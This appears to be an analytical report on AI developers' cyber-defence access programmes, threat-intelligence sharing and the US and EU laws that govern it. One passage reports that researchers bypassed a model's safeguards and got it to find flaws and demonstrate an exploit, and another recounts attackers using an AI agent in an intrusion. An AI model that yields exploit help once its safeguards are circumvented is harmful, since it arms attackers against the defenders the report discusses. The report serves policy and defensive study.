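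Anthropic disputed part of this account. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA". Partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. Anthropic had written confidentiality into its agreements to supply the model.

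The denial makes little practical difference, because a confidentiality clause in a supply agreement can restrict a partner as much as a separate NDA. It is less clear how much this clause restricted, since neither Anthropic nor Gottheimer quoted it. Quartz (2026) notes that Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla had already publicly credited Mythos with finding flaws, so the terms probably did not silence partners completely.

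In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, best practices, tools and code at their own discretion. They may now inform security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. They must still follow the norms of responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure.

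The change was probably not a response to Gottheimer's letter, though his office presents it as one. Tech Brew calls the letter a "Monday letter", which probably means 18 May, the day Anthropic confirmed the change to reporters. By then Anthropic had already begun informing its partners. Unless Gottheimer had raised the matter earlier, his letter is more likely to have prompted the publicity than the decision.

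Gottheimer's argument is strongest for flaws in shared software. If a large hospital finds a serious bug in its patient records system, other hospitals that use the system have the same bug, and some of them could take the system off the internet while they wait for a patch. The argument is much weaker for flaws in a company's own code, such as the bugs Cloudflare found in its systems, because outsiders can't fix them. The argument also doesn't justify publishing everything, which Gottheimer did not ask for.

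A bank could reasonably want to stop Anthropic and the other partners from revealing its unpatched flaws, or even that it was taking part. But that concern does not justify barring the bank from revealing its own findings. If the clause existed to protect the partners, each partner should have been free to waive that protection for itself. The revised terms largely fix this by leaving the decision to the partner.

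However, partners have no duty to share. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* points out that JPMorganChase was the only bank among the programme's named launch partners, so smaller banks depended on partners like it for warnings about shared software. Such a bank might stay silent because its lawyers fear a legal claim over a mistaken warning, or because none of its staff are responsible for telling other banks.

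### How developers vet defenders

A penetration tester and a criminal can ask a model for the same exploit, so developers try to find out who is asking. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it as Daybreak, with two tiers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one access level until October, when the company introduced three tiers. The table draws on OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

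| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Assessing flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents, testing patches | Identity or organisation, and intended use |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Separate approval with stronger verification |
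| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Identity or business registration, and basic account security |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and offensive tool development | Proof of skills and experience, plus stricter account and device security |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Detailed review with the US government |

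Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue go through a government ID check. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device. OpenAI requires individual members to have a paid plan and a physical security key, which prevents a thief from taking over an account with only a stolen password. Daybreak is not available in every region. Organisations apply through a separate form, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, and buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee admission.

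Anthropic asks for more evidence from applicants for Red Team Access. An in-house team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its skill through certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Its employer must show proof of a security programme, such as current certification to ISO/IEC 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. For some other requirements, including background checks on staff, Anthropic relies on the organisation's own declaration. These checks should keep out most anonymous criminals, but they would probably not stop a dishonest employee of a genuine company.

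Approval normally covers only work on a company's own systems or on systems it has permission to test. A security firm that wants to use the models for clients needs further approval from Anthropic, which currently grants it only if clients never direct the model or see its raw answers. OpenAI sends such firms to its partner programme.

Approved customers do not necessarily get the strongest tools. In September, OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. In November, Blue members still had the standard safeguards on Astra, and only Red members could get fewer refusals. Red members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, one of OpenAI's specialised security models.

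Membership also involves monitoring. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme, except some exempted organisations, to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak, so joining does not entitle a customer to Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store prompts and answers. OpenAI may temporarily cut off a customer's access to the models if the customer's traffic looks suspicious enough.

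The data a developer retains can put the customer at risk. A bank that spends a month testing exploits on its own systems gives the developer a fairly complete account of its weaknesses, and anyone who broke into the developer's records could read it. Confidentiality terms therefore need to bind the developer too, and limit which of its employees can see the records and how long it keeps them. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which should reduce the risk.

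Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists threat intelligence as a benefit of these programmes. A vetted company can use a strong model to look for flaws in its own systems, but membership does not oblige the developer to warn it if someone is using a model to plan an attack on it.

### How access can end

On 19 August 2026, members of Daybreak Blue began reporting on OpenAI's public forum that their access had disappeared without notice. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one wrote that OpenAI had approved them on 11 August, and another that they had lost access a day after receiving a welcome email. Someone who appears to be OpenAI staff replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users" and told them to verify their identities again.

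This did not work for some members. One said that three attempts had failed and the site then blocked a fourth. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user wrote that they had used the programme for more than a month, reapplied on OpenAI's advice and learned that they were now ineligible. They said support staff could not restore the old approval or change the new result.

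On its help page, OpenAI wrote that it had fixed "a technical issue in our verification process" and had taken Daybreak Blue away from the individual members affected. It called this its own error and apologised, but did not make clear what the error was. OpenAI may have approved people who did not meet its requirements, which would make it less surprising that some failed the second time. Or it may have removed qualified people by mistake, in which case it was unfair to make them reapply with no guarantee of approval. The forum posts don't show which happened or how many people lost access, because members who got it back had less reason to post.

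The removals affected individual accounts, and OpenAI did not report a similar problem for organisations. But organisations also have little protection if OpenAI suspends them by mistake. According to its help page, OpenAI allowed no appeals or second attempts at verification in August. By November, it allowed another attempt where the site offered one, but support staff still could not overrule a decision.

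Ordinary commercial contracts can give more protection than the Trusted Access addendum, which guarantees no notice. On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed 12 November as the last day, giving Cursor's users 76 days to prepare. OpenAI described this as the maximum notice under the contract.

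Governments can also end access. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those it employs. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the directive.

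Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not detail its security concern. The company understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The technique came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them.

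Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have. But Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests.

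On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Even partners that Anthropic had vetted could therefore lose the model overnight, and foreign partners were more likely to face a long wait.

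Customers could do little about this by contract, because a developer must obey a government order whatever it has promised. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality. Companies could also arrange for important security work to continue on another model. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. Fortune (2026) reports criticism that the government was running an informal licensing system without published criteria or a way to appeal.

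After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give government partners its threat intelligence reports before publication and to notify them of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It made no similar promise to enterprise customers.

### Companies left outside

Smaller companies have the most to lose from selective sharing. Gottheimer complained that Glasswing had excluded organisations of every size across many industries, and that some would never have the money or expertise to use Mythos themselves. The Next Web adds that letting partners share their findings does not give anyone else direct access to the model, so the partners keep their head start. That criticism is fair, but a small bank without the staff to run the model might benefit more from a clear warning about its software than from access to the model.

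OpenAI has argued for wider access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had admitted thousands of people and organisations to Trusted Access for Cyber by May 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*. But it has been nearly as selective as Anthropic with its strongest tools, such as GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities.

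The usual objection to adding recipients is that it makes leaks more likely. Each new recipient adds employees who might misuse their access and accounts that someone might steal. The public evidence is thin, but AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Cyber Restrictions 2026* (2026) mentions that an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions. If the report is right, even a small group of recipients is not secure, but a larger one could still be less secure.

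The strength of this reply depends on what a member could leak. A developer can limit the harm from a stolen account by monitoring and closing it, though it can't undo an attack that has already happened. Once a description of an unpatched flaw leaks, the developer can't take it back. The risk of leaks is therefore a better reason to withhold flaw details from a small hospital than to bar it from using a model under supervision.

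Vetting also tends to favour larger companies, even when size is not a requirement. A regional hospital is less likely than a national bank to have an ISO certificate or a paid bug bounty programme. Anthropic makes some allowance for this by not requiring a certificate for Defense Access and aiming to answer applications for that tier within two days. Small testing firms can also qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work, among other things. A hospital could hire one of these firms if Anthropic has also approved the firm to work for clients.

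Money is another obstacle. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that local governments, nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure can register for access, training and technical help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that registering does not guarantee funding or access. Companies can also get help from security providers in OpenAI's partner programme, who use the models on their clients' behalf.

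These schemes help small companies find flaws in their own systems, but they do not entitle those companies to early warning of flaws that others have found. Before a patch exists, a small company that uses the same software as a Glasswing partner still depends on the partner or the software's maker choosing to warn it.

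## Laws that protect or restrict sharing

A contract between companies doesn't prevent outsiders from suing if a developer's warning wrongly lists an innocent business or includes someone's private messages. Competitors who exchange information can also face antitrust liability. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk for companies that choose to share. European Union law also lets companies share but gives them no comparable protection. Both leave most decisions about warning customers to the developer.

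### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act lets any company share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with any other company or with the federal government, provided the purpose is to protect computer systems or data. A developer can therefore warn a customer without involving an agency. The permission applies despite any other law. That matters to AI developers because American privacy law limits when some online services may disclose their users' messages, and it is unsettled how those limits apply to conversations with a model. While the Act is in force, a developer has less reason to worry about that uncertainty when it shares the part of a conversation that shows an attack method.

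Before sharing, a company must remove any information that it knows to be personal and that is not directly related to the threat. In the invented payroll warning, the company could keep the email address that sent the phishing messages, but it would normally have to remove the names of employees who fell for them. The names of the two victim companies are not personal information, so only the contract protects them.

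Federal agencies seem to have followed their own version of this rule. *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a 2023 finding by inspectors general that agencies removed personal data before sharing anything. The finding doesn't cover companies.

The Act offers four main protections, each with a limit:

| Protection | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
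| Liability | Blocks lawsuits over sharing or receiving the information | The company must follow the Act's rules, and must normally use the Department of Homeland Security's channels if it shares with the government |
| Antitrust | Lets competitors exchange the information and help one another against threats | Excludes prices, costs, customer lists and future competitive plans |
| Privilege | Preserves legal privilege and trade secrets in what a company gives the federal government | Does not extend to what it gives another company |
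| Disclosure | Exempts the information from federal and state public-records laws | Helps only with copies that a government holds |

The privilege clause in CISA 2015 mentions only information given to the federal government, although *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the protection as encouraging competitors to exchange intelligence. If a bank's lawyers commission a report on a break-in and the bank sends the whole report to another bank, it may lose the right to keep the report out of court. Sending a separate list of the attackers' servers and methods would be safer.

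The Act doesn't require anyone to share threat intelligence or to act on a warning. It also doesn't override contracts, so a security company that promised to keep a warning confidential can't use the Act to justify breaking that promise.

### Applying the definitions to three examples

The Act defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any item on a list that includes malicious scanning of a network, ways of defeating security controls, security vulnerabilities, ways of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, servers attackers use to control malware, and the harm an attack causes. The list ends with "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", if no other law prohibits disclosing it. A defensive measure is a technique, device or procedure that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability, as long as it does not damage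 or break into other people's systems without their consent.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 defines "indicator" more broadly than the everyday meaning and does not limit it to technical traces of an attack. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a definition that does have this limit. That definition comes from the government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which sends indicators directly to participants' computers.

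An attacker's domain is the easiest of the three examples to classify. The Act clearly covers the 40 fake payroll domains because they identify a way of tricking users into giving up their passwords. A mail-filter rule that blocks them is a defensive measure. If one of the domains belongs to a small business whose website the criminals took over, the developer can still share it but should leave out the owner's name unless the name relates to the attack.

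The Act also clearly covers an unpatched flaw, even if no attack has occurred, because vulnerabilities are on the list. If Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a hospital's records system, Anthropic could lawfully tell every hospital that uses the system, unless a contract forbids it. The Act does not address whether this would be wise. Coordinated disclosure is a professional norm that the Act does not require.

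Exploit code is less clearly covered. A method of exploiting a vulnerability is on the list, but the company may share only what is necessary to describe it, and only for protection. A working exploit might meet that test if it goes to a maintainer who has to reproduce the bug. Sending it to a thousand customers who only need to know which version to install would be much harder to justify.

The hardest case is a test result for an unreleased model. A developer might want to tell its largest customers, a month before release, how often its new model broke into a simulated company network, and at what cost. The result describes no attacker and identifies no flaw in any product the customers use. The developer would have to rely on the final item on the list, an "attribute of a cybersecurity threat". But the Act defines a threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead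 to an unauthorised attempt to harm one, and nobody outside the developer can yet use the model. A court might accept that the result describes a coming threat, but a cautious lawyer would assume it doesn't.

The developer could improve its position by splitting the report. If the model got in by defeating a particular Windows protection, the Act probably covers a description of how it did so. The Act probably does not cover the success rate and cost, and the release date seems even less likely to count as an indicator. If some of the customers are also competitors, as Google and Microsoft are to OpenAI, the antitrust protection would not cover information about costs or release plans either.

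The Act therefore protects sharing an unpatched flaw more clearly than sharing a success rate, even though the success rate is much safer to publish. This difference in protection may not matter much for a true result that the developer is willing to publish, because few people would have grounds to sue. It matters more for private warnings that are uncertain or involve another company's product, which are also the warnings customers would most like to receive early.

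It is also doubtful whether the Act covers some attacks on AI models. Training a model on a rival's answers, known as distillation, does not require breaking into anything, and the Act excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer service's terms. Jailbreaks may not be covered either. The Act describes a vulnerability as something that helps an attacker defeat a security control, and a model's refusal to write malware may not count as one because it protects other people's computers more than the developer's own.

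In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies exchange threat intelligence, says he could make a good argument that the Act's current definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". He also says the Act would benefit from an update that covers distillation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Both are probably right, since general wording can cover new techniques, but a company that must decide quickly whether to send a warning would prefer explicit wording.

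### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress set the Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) dates the two lapses to 1 October to 12 November 2025 and 31 January to 3 February 2026. The second renewal extended the Act to the end of September 2026, and a stopgap funding bill then moved the deadline to 11 December.

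Companies may keep sharing during a lapse, but the Act no longer protects what they newly share. Congress can restore that protection afterwards. Brown writes in *Congress reauthorizes CISA 2015 through September but then what* that the early 2026 renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date. This helps companies that shared during the gap, though they could not have been sure of it at the time.

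The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants it to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He is angry largely about past efforts by CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act, which is often called "CISA 2015". Peters has introduced one bill that would renew the Act unchanged for ten years and another that would also have covered the first lapse.

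Most others seem to want the Act renewed. In July, the House passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate's defence bill failed a procedural vote that month. In November, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reported that about three dozen business groups were pressing Congress to act before the December deadline.

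On 8 December, House members introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). A longer renewal may become more likely in the new year, when Democrats take over both chambers and Senator Maggie Hassan, a sponsor of the unchanged ten-year extension, is likely to replace Paul as chair (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*).

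Observers disagree about how much harm the uncertainty does. The Congressional Research Service warned that, without the Act, the market for security services and the exchange of threat information between companies "may collapse". No such collapse happened during the six-week lapse. Daniel has not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. His members already had agreements, lawyers and habits in place, so they are the companies least likely to stop. An AI developer setting up its first warning service for customers has none of these, and if it decided not to go ahead, the amount of sharing would not drop.

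GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (20 November 2026) supports some of this concern. GAO interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. Several experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges for defenders who use AI. GAO lists 16 policy options, including improving the sharing of cyber threat information, but does not recommend any particular one.

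According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts also told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools. They favoured a long-term renewal of the Act. The report adds that the Act predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats harder to report. It does not mention that the Act was due to expire three weeks later. The experts' answers are evidence of what worries specialists, but GAO did not measure how many warnings companies had withheld.

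The White House has tried to encourage sharing without waiting for Congress. On 7 December, it told regulators to review their rules and find lawful ways to promote voluntary sharing with the government and within industry (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, describes the aim as easing liability for companies. The memo is a poor substitute for the Act because a regulator can promise not to punish a bank for what the bank reveals in a warning, but generally can't stop a private company from suing it.

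### What ANCHOR-CI leaves uncertain

For years, companies that run critical infrastructure shared information with federal officials in meetings of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which was exempt from the usual open-meeting rules for advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security closed CIPAC in March 2025. Its successor, ANCHOR-CI, lacks the liability shield that companies had relied on.

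Without that shield, companies have to work out whether the 2015 Act protects what they say, and it may cover some statements in a conversation but not others. For example, a developer might tell a meeting of power companies about a flaw in a control system, which is a type of information the Act lists. An official then asks how soon criminals will have a model that can find such flaws. The developer's answer would be useful to everyone at the meeting, but the Act might not cover it because it is a forecast about models.

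The Act's liability protection for sharing with the government normally depends on using Homeland Security's channels, and speaking at a meeting may not count. A developer could send its indicators through those channels before discussing them at a meeting. That would work for a list of servers but not for a frank discussion of which utilities are unprepared. If the Act lapsed, the developer would lose protection for the list too.

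### European rules on voluntary sharing

American protections do not override European privacy law. Morrison Foerster advises international companies to check foreign rules separately. The most important of these is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to information about any identifiable person, including an attacker.

A domain on its own is usually not personal data, but the email address used to register it may be, as may an IP address that someone could link to a person. An online handle such as "JackPoterz", which Anthropic published in the GTG-20006 case, can also be personal data if it singles out one person, even if nobody knows that person's real name.

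The GDPR lets a company share threat intelligence that contains personal data only if it has a legal ground. The usual one is "legitimate interests", which requires the company to weigh its purpose against the person's rights. The regulation's preamble recognises network security as such an interest, as long as the company uses only strictly necessary data. A developer could probably justify sending a bank the address behind an attack on its staff, but would find it harder to justify sending the attacker's full chat history, which might mention family or health. The regulation restricts data about criminal offences more tightly, so formally naming a suspect carries more risk than listing that person's servers. Sending any of this data outside the EU may need further safeguards.

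Two EU laws encourage sharing more directly. NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in important industries such as energy, banking and healthcare, requires member states to let organisations voluntarily exchange information, including vulnerabilities, indicators of compromise, attackers' techniques and information about particular attackers (Article 29). Suppliers can take part, so an AI developer could join a group of hospitals or power companies that use its products. Organisations covered by the directive must tell the authorities when they join or leave such a group.

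The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has a similar provision for finance. Article 45 lets banks, insurers and other financial companies exchange threat intelligence within trusted communities, under rules that protect business secrets, personal data and competition. A developer is not normally a financial company, but the members may agree to include technology suppliers. The financial companies must notify their regulators that they are taking part.

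The test result for an unreleased model may fit these European provisions better than the American one. Both European articles give examples of what companies may share rather than a complete list, and a warning that a new model can break into hardened networks is plainly about security. But this clearer permission is less useful because neither article gives companies immunity from lawsuits over mistaken warnings. EU competition law would also still apply if rival developers used a security group to compare prices or release plans.

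### When companies have to tell customers

Most of these provisions let a company share if it wants to. A few European rules require it to give customers certain information, separately from any incident report it owes to the authorities.

| Rule | Effect | What a customer might receive |
|---|---|---|
| US 2015 Act | Permission | Indicators, defensive measures and flaws that a company chooses to share |
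| NIS2, Article 29 | Permission | Threat information exchanged within a group |
| DORA, Article 45 | Permission | Threat intelligence exchanged among financial companies |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Duty | Steps to take against a significant threat to users of a service |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Duty | News of a flaw in a product that attackers are already exploiting |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Duty | Documentation of a general-purpose model for companies that build on it |

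Under Article 23 of NIS2, a cloud provider that learns of a serious threat to its customers must tell those who may be affected what they can do about it and, where appropriate, what the threat is. Some AI developers may count as cloud providers because they sell access to models over the internet, but that depends on the service and on national law. Even then, the duty concerns threats to people who use the service. If criminals use Claude to plan an attack on a hospital's old email server, Anthropic probably would not have to warn the hospital just because the hospital also buys Claude.

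The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. From 11 September 2026, its reporting rules require a maker to inform affected users when it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. The maker of a payment terminal that contains wolfSSL could have to give its customers such a warning. The duty does not cover the thousands of AI-found flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

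The duty in Article 53 of the AI Act is the only one of these aimed specifically at developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, these developers have had to give companies that build AI systems on a new model enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations". A hospital that builds its own booking assistant on the model probably qualifies for this information, even if only its staff use the assistant, but a hospital that only buys chatbot accounts for its staff does not. Developers may still protect their trade secrets, and the Act exempts some open-source models.

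It is doubtful whether this includes a model's ability to attack networks. The Act's list of minimum contents covers mostly practical details, such as the tasks a model is meant for, the inputs it accepts and how to connect it to other software, and does not include results of attack tests. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks, but they report on those mainly to the European Commission's AI Office.

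Customers that build on a model can still ask its developer for the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to answer these requests, usually within 14 days. A European company that started building on GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November could have asked OpenAI how the model performed in attack tests, two weeks before AISI published its results. OpenAI might have replied that the company didn't need this information to build its product, and it is unclear under the EU AI Act whether OpenAI could refuse for that reason.

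## Security vendors and industry groups as channels

Most sharing is voluntary, so AI developers choose whom to tell, usually organisations that defend many others. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic regularly shares technical indicators, attackers' techniques and findings from its investigations with partners in government and industry. A hospital is more likely to benefit from this information through a security product it already uses than through a message from Anthropic.

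Security vendors are useful channels because an AI developer seldom knows what its customers have to protect. Anthropic can see that a hospital has bought Claude, but not which firewall the hospital uses. The hospital's security vendor knows, and can send one new detection rule to thousands of customers. Many customers also lack the staff to use raw intelligence. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that many American local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. However, a customer that relies on a vendor gets only the intelligence the vendor decides to pass on.

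### From a developer's finding to a customer's alert

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers had Claude Code exploit a flaw in a victim's public web server. The flaw let them send commands through the server into the company's internal cloud network. There, Claude Code collected service account tokens, which programs use to prove their identity to one another, and used them to reach other systems.

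Suppose a security vendor reads Anthropic's account and writes a rule that raises an alert whenever a web server's token appears on another machine. The vendor tests the rule on a month of its customers' records and gets 400 matches. Its analysts find that 396 come from backup and monitoring programs and four look like attacks. After they exclude the programs they recognise, 20 matches remain, including all four suspicious ones, so the share of alerts worth investigating rises from one in a hundred to one in five.

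Anthropic sees what attackers do with Claude, but it could not have made this improvement because it doesn't see how backup software normally behaves. The vendor might also notice that two of the four suspicious matches involve the same server address, which would give it an indicator Anthropic never had. However, the exclusions would let an attacker get past the rule by imitating a well-known backup program.

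The customer sees only an alert that someone has used a web server's credentials on an unfamiliar machine. With a managed service, in which the vendor's staff watch the network and respond, the customer may just get a note that an analyst cancelled the token overnight. The customer wouldn't learn from either message that the rule came from an attack in which an AI agent chose many of the next steps itself, or that the agent also stole SSH keys, another kind of credential. A customer that replaced only the token could therefore leave the attacker with a way back in. The vendor could prevent this by attaching two or three sentences about the original attack, with its date and how confident Anthropic was.

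### Anthropic's data in Verizon's breach report

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines data from an AI developer with evidence from victims. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from its own investigations, public sources and almost a hundred contributors, including insurers and police forces. Anthropic supplied 11 months of data on 793 banned attackers, an earlier version of its 832-account study. Verizon received the ATT&CK techniques these attackers had sought help with. Customers can read the resulting statistics but not the attackers' conversations or server addresses.

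Verizon's main addition was to compare what attackers asked Claude for with how breaches began. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%. But phishing started 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier. Verizon suggests AI may not be making phishing much more successful against organisations. That is plausible, although the number of phishing breaches could still have risen if total breaches did. Verizon also did not measure fraud against individuals, where better-written messages might help criminals more.

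Verizon also tested whether attackers were using AI to try unusual methods. It counted how many malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue already used each technique that Anthropic had observed. The median was 55, and under 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concludes that defenders need to keep up with faster attacks but do not need to reinvent their defences. However, a new program can use a familiar technique and still evade existing detection rules. The breaches Verizon studied also ended in October 2025, before the release of Mythos Preview or either Astra model.

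The same risk ratings can seem alarming or reassuring, depending on how they are grouped. Verizon reports that 99% of Anthropic's attackers were at low or medium risk, while Guru and colleagues emphasise that 56% were at medium risk or above in the second half of their study. Both figures can be true because each includes the medium group. A security manager who read only one could get the wrong impression.

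Others dropped more context when they repeated the findings. The Verizon DBIR reported that 31% of all breaches began with an exploited software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, carried a headline that attributed 31% of recent breaches to AI-assisted attacks. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* made the same mistake.

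Verizon's publicity probably contributed to the confusion. The report's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), put the 31% figure next to a claim that AI was speeding up attacks. On its website, Verizon also used 15 to describe how widely AI was helping with attack techniques, without explaining that this was the median per attacker.

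### What OpenAI and Anthropic give their security partners

OpenAI's partner programme mostly shares the use of a model. When it began in June 2026, security companies could build GPT-5.5 into their products and services. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* explains that customers would benefit from the model's defensive abilities while the partners kept direct access to it.

Check Point, which makes firewalls, joined OpenAI's Daybreak programme before it had a product ready. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* reports that the company was still working out where the models would help and planned a gradual rollout. OpenAI's page for the programme, now called the *Daybreak Defense Network*, describes Check Point using the models to study known flaws and create protections. Customers can use these protections to block attacks on the flaws without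 seeing the models' analysis.

Partners can also combine the models with evidence that OpenAI lacks. Cloudflare carries its customers' web traffic, so it can see which flaws attackers are trying to exploit on which sites. It uses this information with OpenAI's models to decide which flaws are most urgent, propose patches and plan temporary protections on its own network. A model with only the source code could find the same flaws but could not identify which ones attackers were already trying to exploit. Cyber Daily reports that Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, expects the combination to help companies act on threat intelligence quickly.

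Other partners offer managed services, in which their own staff run the model and give the customer the results. The partner may therefore have a far more permissive model than its customer can get. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* describes an OpenAI test in August, in which the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of complex hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. OpenAI reserved GPT-5.6-Cyber for its Red tier. Pipeline's *OpenAI Boosts Cyber Defenses with Daybreak Program Expansion*, a copy of OpenAI's announcement, lists identity checks, agreed limits on testing, logging and human oversight among the possible safeguards.

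None of the uses listed on OpenAI's page involves giving partners information about criminals who misuse ChatGPT. A bank whose vendor joins Daybreak may get better scanning and faster protections, but it should not assume that OpenAI will warn the vendor about an attacker targeting the bank. The bank should also ask who checks the model's work, because CyberScoop cites research in which models close to the best available sometimes introduced new bugs or failed to fix a flaw fully.

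Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, reports that Anthropic will give security companies threat research, along with its models and on-site engineers, through its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, announced on 8 October 2026. The 11 founding partners include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and industrial-system specialists such as Dragos and Nozomi Networks. They will use these resources to find and fix flaws in the systems of power companies, water utilities and other operators.

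The specialists know things about these systems that Anthropic can't learn from conversations with Claude. For example, Claude might find a flaw in a water pump's controller and suggest a patch. A specialist may know that installing the patch means stopping the pump, and advise the utility to block outside connections to the controller until the next planned maintenance. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, quotes Anthropic's view that infrastructure "is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

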